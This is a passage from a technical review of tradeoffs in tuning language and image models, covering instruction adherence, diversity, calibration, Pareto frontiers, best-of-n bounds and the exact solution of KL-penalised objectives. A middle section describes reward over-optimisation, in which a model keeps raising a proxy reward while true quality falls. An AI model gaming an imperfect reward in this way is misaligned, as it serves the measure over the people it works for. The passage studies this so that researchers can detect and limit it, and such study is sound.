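Conversely, when Wu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, a chat model, on the passage tasks, its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%. On one test set, the score fell by 36.8% overall and by 22.0% among answers whose length had hardly changed.

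Mixing the two kinds of data reduced the conflict, and a method called RESET reduced it further. RESET starts from a model trained on the mixture and samples several answers to each prompt. Automatic judges score the answers for instruction following, faithfulness and task performance, and the model trains on the best ones. One round with 8,000 examples raised faithfulness by up to 18.8% over mixing alone, without lowering the instruction-following score. The method is close to preference tuning with a reward for faithfulness. The result suggests that the loss came from gaps in the training data, and that rewarding both instruction following and faithfulness can recover some of it.

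### Reasoning against adherence

Reasoning training usually rewards a model for a correct final answer, whether or not it follows the user's other instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF to test how this affects instruction adherence. MathIF is a set of 420 maths problems, each with one to three added instructions that a program can check. For example, a model might have to solve an olympiad problem without using commas, or end its answer with an exact phrase.

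The best of the 23 open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction on only 50.71% of the problems. Adding the instructions also lowered the maths scores of all but two models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for instance, fell from 52.86% to 31.67%. That drop comes from handling two demands at once and would occur even if training had done no harm.

Fu and colleagues conclude that improving a model's reasoning often reduces its adherence to instructions. Across their models, however, those that solved more problems without added instructions also tended to follow more instructions, with a correlation of about 0.77, probably because the better models had better training of every kind. Testing for the tradeoff therefore requires comparing models trained from the same base. On IFEval and FollowBench, another instruction test, reasoning versions scored below ordinary instruction-tuned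 versions of the same base model. In further experiments, both supervised training on long worked solutions and reinforcement learning often reduced adherence, especially as the reasoning got longer. Limiting the length of the reasoning improved adherence but reduced accuracy.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. Frontier models score nearly perfectly on IFEval, so reasoning training doesn't prevent a model from following simple instructions. Most models still do poorly on the combined constraints in *ComplexIF*, but that result doesn't show whether reasoning training is the cause.

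### Predicting what people do

Social scientists increasingly use language models to simulate people, which requires predicting what people would do rather than what they should do. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their aligned versions at predicting 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. In one game, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum that lost value each round. In another, a buyer decided 20 times whether to trust a seller who profited from every sale.

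Each model received the rules and the history so far, and the researchers recorded the probabilities it gave to the possible decisions. They correlated these probabilities with what the people did. They excluded pairs in which neither model predicted well or one rarely gave a usable decision, which left 235 comparisons. The base model predicted better in 213 of them and the finished model in 22. Base models still predicted better about five times as often when both models received identical prompts, so the chat template doesn't explain the result.

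The finished models did better in simpler settings:

| Setting | Base model wins | Finished model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Games with a single round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |

The finished models' predictions in single-round games were closer to the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. People's choices in those games also followed the equilibrium fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.62. Over several rounds, however, people retaliate, return favours and remember who lied. Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning shifts predictions towards behaviour that people approve of, which helps only where people behave that way. If tuning had simply damaged the models' knowledge of human behaviour, their predictions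 should have been worse in the single-round games and lotteries too.

The comparison can't separate preference tuning from supervised fine-tuning, because the finished models had usually been through both. The loss matters only for some uses. For example, someone who wants advice on a fair offer may be better served by a model that describes good conduct than by one that accurately predicts spiteful behavior.

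### Prose that is harder to read

Complaints that AI prose has become hard to follow are now common. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more difficult reading. They include:

- relative clauses that leave out "that", as in "the job you hate";
- nouns used as verbs, as in "calendar it";
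- things as the subjects of verbs that normally need a person or animal, as in "this asymmetry bites";
- three or more nouns in a row;
- long distances between words that depend on each other;
- pairs of words that rarely occur together.

Researchers collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models and compared them with human writing. All nine leading models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, used more rare word pairs than people did, and more often used things as the subjects of verbs that usually take a person. In conversation, most of the nine also had longer gaps between grammatically linked words, more strings of nouns and more relative clauses without "that".

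To test whether the subject matter was responsible for these constructions, Clark and colleagues had a program translate the models' sentences into Japanese and back. Most of the constructions became rarer, which shows that the same content could be put another way. But machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, so human prose would probably lose some of these features too. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the size of any one model's change.

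*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect on reading time with a model trained on recordings of people's eye movements, without testing readers directly. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles without changing the facts. The predicted time per word rose by 1.57%, from 229.9 to 233.4 milliseconds, as the words became longer and less common. The rewrites were also shorter, so the predicted total time fell by 1.19%. Both effects are very small, and the prediction model is typically off by about 15 milliseconds per word for a given text. Averaging over hundreds of articles removes random errors, but not a consistent error on AI prose, which the model had never seen in training. The effects may also be larger outside news, because Clark and colleagues found smaller effects in essays than in long conversations and coding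 sessions.

Neither study shows that preference tuning makes prose harder to read. Cekini and colleagues tested no base models. Clark and colleagues included base versions of Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, but only for essays. In the Olmo family, the effects were small or absent in the base model, larger in Instruct and largest in Think, where they were as large as in the leading models. This links the problem to training after the base model. But Instruct and Think both went through all three later stages, so the comparison doesn't show which stage was responsible.

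Clark and colleagues suspect that checkable rewards, more than human feedback, make models' prose less readable. Earlier research found that human-feedback training favours longer answers, whereas rewarding a model only for solving a problem does nothing to keep its writing readable and may favour using fewer tokens. To test this, they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to turn structured records into English sentences, with a penalty for length. Each record had two correct wordings, usually of different lengths, such as one with an optional "that" and one without.

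Without a KL penalty, every length penalty tested made the model choose the shorter wording almost every time, whereas people use both wordings, depending on the context. The model also began to drop "that" in phrases it hadn't been trained on, such as "sure that". With a KL penalty, the shift to shorter wording was more gradual. The change spread to only one of the four unrelated constructions tested, and only without the KL penalty.

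The experiment shows that pressure to be brief can change a model's grammar even when nobody asks for terse prose. Its outputs were single sentences from a small model, and it doesn't show that leading developers apply such a penalty or that one caused their models' style. The style can improve from one release to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of these difficult features, although only eight of the differences had non-overlapping confidence intervals.

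## How should a tradeoff be plotted and compared?

Most of the comparisons so far score a model on each axis once before tuning and once after, which can show a loss but not a tradeoff. To show a tradeoff, researchers have to run each method at several settings and compare the resulting curves.

Suppose an untuned image model scores 40 for adherence and 90 for diversity. Method X changes these scores to 70 and 60, and method Y changes them to 78 and 50. These scores alone don't show whether Y is better than X, worse, or much the same method with stronger training. If stronger training would raise X's adherence to 78, Y is better at that level if X's diversity would fall to 40, but worse if it would fall only to 55. The curves of diversity against adherence for the two methods may also cross, so that X suits people who need variety and Y suits people who need close adherence.

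### Settings to vary

Running a method at a series of values of one setting is called a sweep. Five settings are common:

| Setting | What it changes | What stays fixed | Cost of another point |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | How heavily training penalises distance from the reference model | Reward, data, starting model | A new training run |
| Training steps | How far one run has gone | Reward, data, β | A saved checkpoint |
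| Temperature | How strongly sampling favours likely tokens | The model's weights | New outputs |
| Guidance scale | How strongly an image model follows the prompt while removing noise | The model's weights | New pictures |
| Merge weight | The share of the tuned model in an average of the weights before and after tuning | Both original models | One average and new outputs |

Guidance works by running the image network twice at each denoising step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The sampler then combines the two predictions:

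$$\lambda\,g(\text{prompt})+(1-\lambda)\,g(\text{empty})$$

At a guidance scale λ of 1, the guided prediction is the ordinary prompted prediction. At 7.5, it is 7.5 times the prompted prediction minus 6.5 times the unprompted one, which exaggerates the difference the prompt makes.

A sweep over β can be misleading if every run has the same number of steps. A large β imposes a heavy penalty that slows learning, so those runs may be unfinished. Saving checkpoints from each run helps separate the effect of β from the effect of incomplete training.

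Temperature and guidance matter even in a study of training, because users can adjust them without further training. Lowering the temperature of an untuned model makes its answers less varied and often more accurate. Tuning is an improvement over adjusting these settings only if the tuned model beats the untuned one across the range of temperatures a user might choose.

Researchers can use tradeoff curves to compare methods on one axis at the same value of the other. *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* (2026) does this for three methods of increasing image diversity. It changes one parameter per method, keeps the rest fixed, and compares the methods at matched levels of diversity.

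### Reward against distance

The historical template for such plots is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied how true quality changes as a model trains harder on an imperfect reward. Paying people to judge every point on the curve would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced them. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

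The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The first formula is for best-of-*n* sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of *n* answers, and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the best-of-*n* score peaks at *d* = 2.5, a KL of 6.25, and returns to its starting value at a KL of 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000, which makes it much more convincing than a curve fitted to data they already had.

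Gao and colleagues also found a problem with using KL as the horizontal axis. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* for the same gain, which makes it look much less efficient. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Some changes to a model also increase its KL without affecting reward. They therefore advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised, though it works well within one method.

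In one study, adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given KL, though this result may depend on the training settings. For images, Liu and colleagues found that the penalty did more than early stopping does. Plotting the checkpoints of an unpenalised run beside the endpoints of penalised runs would settle the question for any new model. If the endpoints fall on the same curve as the checkpoints, the penalty has the same effect as stopping early but takes more compute.

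DPO's curves show the same rise and fall, even though it has no separate reward model to over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β. GPT-4's verdicts replaced the gold score. Win rates rose with KL and then fell, and the smallest model deteriorated soonest. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked after a quarter of a pass through the data, so a study that reports only the final checkpoint can understate what the method achieves.

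Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in *d* fitted about as well as the formula, so the existence of a peak is better established than the exact shape of the curve. Neither DPO's training loss nor its accuracy at ranking answer pairs predicted the win rate within a model size, so a developer has to judge actual outputs to find the peak.

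How far a model can safely move also depends on how much preference data went into the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simplified model in which rewards follow a bell curve. The achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL budget. Beyond about log *M*, extra KL gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as much data therefore supports only about 2.3 more units of KL. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain fitted the square root of log *M* with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. But log *M* without the square root reached 0.990, so the data for that proxy barely distinguish the two.

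All these plots have a single measure of quality on the vertical axis, so a study of diversity or calibration needs to plot that property on one axis.

### The best-of-n baseline

Best-of-*n* deserves a place on nearly every plot because it needs no tuning. The reference model writes *n* answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the winner. Raising *n* traces a curve, and the distance from the reference model has a simple limit:

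$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\le \log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For *n* = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.835. For *n* = 1,000 it is still only 5.9.

Many papers, including Gao and colleagues', treated the formula as exact. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound and can be far too high. Suppose a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the reward favours the first. However large *n* is, selection can at most choose the first answer every time, which gives a KL of log 2, or 0.693. The formula is accurate when no single answer is likely, as with long texts. It is least accurate for short answers and for models whose outputs have already collapsed, where it makes best-of-*n* look less efficient than it is.

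Beirami and colleagues also show that a best-of-*n* answer beats a fresh answer from the reference model at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, by the reward model's own scoring. This is because the fresh answer is one of *n* + 1 draws, each equally likely to be the best. With 16 answers the limit is 94%. They cite several studies in which best-of-*n* gave better win rates for its KL than reinforcement learning did. But best-of-*n* needs more computing because every reply takes *n* attempts, so a fair plot should show how much computing each method uses per answer.

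### Frontiers for image models

Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, applied the same idea to pictures. They took four versions of Stable Diffusion and varied the guidance scale and a filter that kept only the pictures with the best CLIPScore. One version, SDXL-Turbo, has no guidance setting, so they varied only its filter. Each combination of model and settings gave one point. They scored consistency, their word for prompt adherence, with a question-answering method. They measured diversity and realism in two ways, by comparing whole collections of pictures with real photographs and by scoring the pictures for each prompt separately.

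Consistency and realism mostly rose together, and diversity fell as either improved. The older versions, 1.5 and 2.1, had the most diverse points on the frontier. The newer SDXL had the best consistency, at over 95%, and SDXL-Turbo had the highest realism on the whole-collection measure. Raising the guidance scale from about 1 to 3 gave the largest gain in consistency, and raising it beyond 7.5 usually did not improve realism. On pictures of everyday objects from six world regions, version 1.5, the oldest model, was on the frontier for every region.

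Whether SDXL was on the frontier depended on the measure. It was on the frontier with DreamSim, a newer network that tracks human judgements of similarity, but fell well short on realism and diversity with the older image-recognition features used for whole collections. Astolfi and colleagues suspect that the older features penalise SDXL's smooth surfaces. Their study can't show that preference tuning caused the lost diversity, because the four versions also differ in architecture and other aspects of training.

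*Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders* (2025) found a similar pattern in eight image models, including FLUX and DALL·E 3. The generated images often matched their prompts better than real pictures match their captions, but their content was much less diverse.

The newest study, *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (Metzer, Elad and colleagues, 2026), mathematically derives a frontier between alignment and divergence as the guidance scale changes. Alignment is how strongly the model's own predictions link a picture to its prompt. Divergence is the KL divergence from what the model would produce for that prompt without extra guidance. On the best possible frontier, the rate at which divergence rises with alignment equals the guidance scale minus 1. That rate is 1 unit of divergence per unit of alignment at a scale of 2, and 6.5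 at a scale of 7.5.

They also define coverage, roughly the share of the model's unprompted range of pictures that remains. Guidance multiplies coverage by *e*^−(gain + cost), so a gain of 1 at a cost of 0.5 leaves about 22% of what the prompt alone allowed. In pictures from FLUX.2, corgis in space all shared one pose on a bicycle by a guidance scale of 6.25, while houses stayed varied up to 13. A scale that suits some prompts can therefore greatly reduce variety for others.

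In the experiments, the standard sampler fell short of the frontier, and a modified form of guidance came closer on two FLUX.2 models, so part of the measured degradation comes from the sampler. The rest is unavoidable only under Metzer and colleagues' definition, which counts any departure from the model's unguided output as degradation, even one that removes ugly pictures. They acknowledge that moderate guidance often improves quality. Because each model is compared with its own unguided output, the smaller FLUX.2 model's higher curve doesn't by itself make it the better image generator.

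### Hypervolume

Researchers who compare many frontiers often want one number for each. The usual choice is hypervolume. For two axes, it is the area between a set of points and a reference point that is worse than all of them:

$$\mathrm{HV}(S)=\operatorname{area}\Big(\bigcup_{(x,y)\in S}[x_0,x]\times[y_0,y]\Big)$$

Each point (*x*, *y*) and the reference point (*x*₀, *y*₀) are opposite corners of a rectangle, and the formula counts overlapping areas only once.

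The Flow-GRPO runs trained on GenEval's checks give a small example. The untuned model's GenEval and DeQA scores are (0.63, 4.07), compared with (0.95, 2.77) for the run without a KL penalty and (0.95, 4.01) for the run with one. The reference point for this example is (0.5, 2.5).

1. The untuned model's rectangle is 0.13 × 1.57, or 0.204.
2. The penalised run's rectangle is 0.45 × 1.51, or 0.680.
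3. They overlap in an area of 0.13 × 1.51, or 0.196.
4. The total is 0.204 + 0.680 − 0.196, or about 0.687 before rounding.

The unpenalised run adds no area because its rectangle lies entirely inside the penalised run's. The untuned model adds only 0.008, although it has the best picture quality of the three.

Now compare the untuned model with the unpenalised run alone. Neither dominates the other, and the winner depends on choices that have nothing to do with the models:

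| Reference point and scale | Untuned | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2.5) | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| (0, 0) | 2.56 | 2.63 |
| (0.5, 2.5), with adherence counted in halvings of the failure rate | 0.68 | 0.90 |

In the last row, cutting failures from 50% to 25% counts as much as cutting them from 10% to 5%. That is a reasonable way to measure progress, and it reverses the ranking. Switching from fractions to percentages would not reverse it, provided the reference point was rescaled too. The penalised run dominates the unpenalised one, so it scores higher in every row. It is therefore safer to report dominance first and hypervolume as a supplement.

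Hypervolume also favours whoever tests more settings, since an extra point can enlarge the area but never shrink it. It does not account for noise either. Liu and colleagues give no error bars for these scores, and the untuned model is on the frontier only because of a difference of 0.06 in DeQA. The two scores also come from different prompts, so each point combines adherence on one set of pictures with quality on another.

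### Common faults

Janiak and colleagues plotted PPO, DPO, KTO, ORPO and best-of-16 on a radar chart with five axes, with one shape per method and all at temperature 1. They concluded that PPO best balances brevity with offering helpful alternatives when it refuses a harmful request. The chart can't show how much a different β might have moved PPO or any other method. The area of each shape also depends on the order of the axes.

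It is just as common to leave the baseline's sampling untuned, as AR-GRPO does. Slocum and colleagues did better by comparing their method with DPO models sampled at various temperatures and with three ways of cutting off unlikely tokens. This comparison was worth making because raising the temperature has limits. At 1.4, their DPO model's two-sentence story about a doctor broke down into stray code and foreign characters. *Exploring More to Solve More* (2026) likewise plots a full temperature curve as the baseline for its method of diversifying text.

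Choosing settings on the test data makes a method look better than it is, because the best of many noisy results is partly luck. *Steepest Guidance* (2026) picks the strength of guidance by grid search for each prompt, reward, model and method. Someone with a new prompt would have to repeat the search to get comparable results. Aouad and colleagues chose the best *n* for each reward model on the same 128 prompts they used to report the gain. With 8,192 answers per prompt, the bias is probably small, but choosing *n* on separate prompts would have avoided it.

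Averages can hide a loss, as Janiak and colleagues' combined diversity score hid the fall in embedding distance. Zhai, Kasa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* that a sum of reward and diversity has the same weakness. A set of four pictures can get a high total if one is bad but very different from the others. They therefore plot the reward of the worst picture in each set against the set's diversity.

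Counting distinct correct answers can also hide narrowing, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a problem has two solutions. Before training, a model is right 10% of the time and splits its correct answers evenly between them. Afterwards, it is right 90% of the time but gives the first solution in nine out of ten correct answers. The expected number of distinct correct solutions in eight attempts rises from 0.67 to 1.53, although the model now strongly favours one of them. d'Aliberti and colleagues instead measure the chance that two correct answers differ, which falls from 0.50 to 0.18. On the first three levels of their benchmark, leading models answered 99.1% of questions correctly and scored 0.232 on this measure, while a small model that answered 27.3% correctly scored 0.570.

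Error bars should cover the prompts, the samples and the training run. Janiak and colleagues resampled their prompts to get confidence intervals, but this doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) repeats each run three times. On FLUX.1-dev, its method beat a GRPO baseline by 0.033 (interval 0.010 to 0.055) when scored by one face classifier, but under two other evaluators the intervals included zero. Too few prompts can also hide a real difference. When *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) drastically cut its prompt set, it could no longer distinguish Google's Imagen 3 from Imagen 2.5.

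Finally, a "Pareto improvement" means little without a strong baseline. The penalised Flow-GRPO run is a Pareto improvement on the unpenalised one but not on the untuned model, and DiverseGRPO's gains were only over unpenalised Flow-GRPO. Zhai and colleagues make a narrower and better-supported claim. Over the range of diversity that both methods reach, their curve dominates that of FK steering, which copies high-scoring pictures while they are still forming. At equal diversity, their largest gain in the worst picture's reward was 0.43 points on FLUX.1-dev and 0.70 on another model, SANA, with a different reward.

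### A reporting checklist

- Plot the untuned model and best-of-*n* alongside every tuned model.
- Sweep at least one setting per method, with a similar number of values for each, and list them.
- Tune temperature or guidance for the baselines as carefully as for the new method.
- Choose settings on one set of prompts and report results on another.
- Compare methods at equal adherence or equal diversity, and only where their curves overlap.
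- Show each measure separately before averaging, including the worst prompts or tasks.
- Repeat the training with several seeds, and give intervals that cover seeds and prompts.
- If hypervolume appears, state the reference point and scale, and check whether the ranking survives a change in either.
- State the computing cost of training and of each output.

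## Does the training objective force the tradeoff?

Experiments can't show that a tradeoff is unavoidable, so most arguments about whether it is start from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. The form of this objective doesn't force a model to lose diversity or calibration, but with ordinary rewards and the small KL penalty weights (β) that developers usually choose, the model that scores best on it is often repetitive and overconfident.

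### The exact solution

For a single prompt, *x* drops out of the notation, and the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

Finding the best π takes three steps.

1. Writing the reward as the logarithm of an exponential brings both terms under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

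2. The denominators don't add up to 1 over all outputs, so they aren't probabilities. Dividing each by their sum, *Z*, gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

3. In terms of π*, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

*Z* doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

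So the best model gives each output its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats this as an application of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The algebra is the same for pictures. *DreOPD* (2026) proves the result for flow models with bounded rewards, and *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) applies it to both finished outputs and the starting noise.

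The solution assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training reaches the optimum. For any two outputs, *Z* cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{\,(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

Much of the debate about diversity comes down to this ratio.

### Near-ties and rare answers

Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and their rewards differ by 0.1. A reward model trained on comparisons gives that gap when labelers prefer the better answer only 52.5% of the time. The exact solution then depends heavily on β:

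| β | Ratio of the better answer to the other | Share of the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | Almost exactly 100% |

InstructGPT used a β of 0.02, at which a near-tie among labelers becomes a near-certainty in the model.

When two answers have equal rewards, the exact solution keeps the ratio between their probabilities in the reference model. Suppose a maths problem has two correct methods, and the reference model uses the first 30% of the time, uses the second 2% of the time, and is wrong the rest of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a β of 0.1, the exact solution uses the first method about 94% of the time and the second about 6%, and is almost never wrong. The second method is about three times as common as before, but the first is still 15 times as common as the second. Lowering β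 wouldn't change this ratio, because β has no effect on it when the rewards are equal.

This solution keeps the original mix of correct answers, so quality-filtered diversity shouldn't fall. But in Karouzos and colleagues' HumanEval results, one model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning wrote correct programs that were less varied than the base model's. Unless that difference comes only from comparing different problems, the exact solution for a correctness-only reward can't explain it.

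When the rarer answer is also the better one, β determines which comes out more likely. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the more common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 1.7%, while the rarer one has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of about 0.26%. The two come out equally likely at a β of 0.13, and the better answer is more likely only if β is smaller.

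### From calibrated to overconfident

The same formula can turn a calibrated model into an overconfident one. Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of two-option questions. One option is right on 60% of them, and the model gives that option a 60% probability, so it is perfectly calibrated. Training then gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The model has to use the same probabilities on every question in the group, so only the average rewards matter. These are 0.6 for the likelier option and 0.4 for the other. With a β of 0.1, the new probability of the likelier option is

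$$\frac{0.6\,e^{0.6/0.1}}{0.6\,e^{0.6/0.1}+0.4\,e^{0.4/0.1}}\approx 0.92$$

The model is now 92% confident in an answer that is right 60% of the time. Its average reward is higher because the accuracy of its sampled answers has risen from 52% to 58%. With a β of 0.02, its confidence would be 99.997%.

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the real frequencies of answers, but a reward for correctness is highest when the model always chooses the most likely answer. Rewarding correctness therefore leads to overconfidence, but only because the reward ignores how confident the model is. This applies only to the probabilities the model assigns to answers, not to the confidence it states in words.

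### Do common settings specify collapse?

GX-Chen and colleagues count a solution as diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. Common settings fail this standard in two ways. A small β turns slight differences in reward into very large differences in probability, and when rewards are equal, good answers that were rare before tuning stay rare. They conclude that diversity collapse naturally results from solving the training problem correctly.

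The first failure can remove variety that the reference model had. The second can't explain why a tuned model is less diverse than the model it came from, because it only fails to add variety that the reference model lacked.

Other researchers blame the direction of the KL penalty. The usual "reverse" penalty averages over the tuned model's outputs, and many people expect it to make a model settle on one kind of answer. A "forward" penalty averages over the reference model's outputs, so it should discourage the tuned model from dropping any of them. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes GRPO's collapse to the reverse direction. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition holds for models too simple to match their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can cover both peaks with either penalty, if the exact solution has two peaks. With the forward penalty,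 that solution is

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula assumes finite rewards and a reference model that can already produce an answer with the highest reward. Here too, equal rewards preserve the old ratio.

For two equally likely answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9, the forward penalty gives the better answer 91% of the probability at a β of 0.02, and the reverse penalty gives it 99.3%. Both directions therefore favour one answer, as GX-Chen and colleagues argue, but the choice of direction still matters a good deal. At a β of 0.001, the forward penalty gives the better answer 99.5% of the probability, so it still produces the other answer once in 200 tries, while the reverse penalty makes that answer practically impossible.

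Their simplest experiment also points to a cause outside the exact solution. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer with either 1 or 2 at random and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and several seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one number. Most settled on 1, which the base model favoured, and the rest on 2. With equal rewards, the exact solution keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it can't turn a mild preference for 1 into a model that always answers 2.

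### Collapse during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study how probabilities change while a model trains on reward alone, without a KL penalty. If outcome *i* has probability *p_i* and an advantage *a_i* (its reward minus the current average), then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j$$

This assumes that the model has one adjustable score per outcome, converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, and follows the exact gradient in tiny steps. The gradient weights each outcome's advantage by the outcome's current probability, so the more probable of two equally good outcomes gains more.

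Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 20% of the time and a wrong answer the remaining 50%, with all wrong answers treated as one outcome. The first answer makes up 60% of correct answers at first. Under this equation, its share rises to 69% when the error rate has fallen to 10%, 83% at 1% and 93% at 0.1%.

Sinha and colleagues call this collapse a structural consequence of maximising expected reward. That is right when one answer has the highest reward, because pure reward maximisation favours putting all the probability on that answer, as *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) also notes. The claim is too strong when the two correct answers have equal rewards, because every mix of them then earns the same expected reward. The drift in that case comes from how gradient steps change softmax scores. The equation from evolutionary theory that Liu, Huang and colleagues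 applied to image styles would leave the ratio between the two answers unchanged.

A KL penalty opposes this pressure, and developers have to tune its weight, β, to balance the two. An entropy bonus rewards varied choices, but in one experiment by Sinha and colleagues, a policy trained using GRPO with this bonus still put most of its probability on one of four equally good regions in a grid world.

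Chance can also narrow the range of a model's outputs. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied a model that finds paths through a network, assuming that each step depends only on its current position and its goal. Once the model makes no errors, training makes whichever valid path it happens to sample more likely. These updates cancel out on average, but a path that gains probability early is more likely to be sampled again. The researchers proved that without a KL penalty, the model's expected distance from an even spread over valid steps never falls from one update to the next.

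In their experiments, the model without a penalty eventually gave only one path for each start and goal. Models with a penalty kept more variety but made more errors. Such random drift would also explain why some runs in the random-number experiment settled on 2.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) separates the two sources of collapse in the same way. The exact solution preserves the ratios among equally correct answers, so any narrowing among them comes from the optimisation. The paper contrasts this with a form of self-distillation in which the teacher is the model after seeing a correct answer and the student is the same model without it. The exact solution for self-distillation favours answers that resemble the examples shown to the teacher, so that objective can itself cause narrowing. In a toy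 problem with two equally good regions, GRPO covered both at any positive β, while self-distillation settled on one at every β.

### Majority and minority preferences

If 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% prefer another, a model could represent them by giving each answer in proportion. Slocum and colleagues show how far the exact solution is from doing this. When a fraction *p* of people prefer answer *y* to the alternative and the reward model reflects their preferences exactly, the solution is

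$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$$

With equal reference probabilities and a β of 0.1, an 80/20 split becomes 4¹⁰ to 1, about a million to one. A 55/45 split becomes 88/12.

Slocum and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which they divide into two terms:

$$-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

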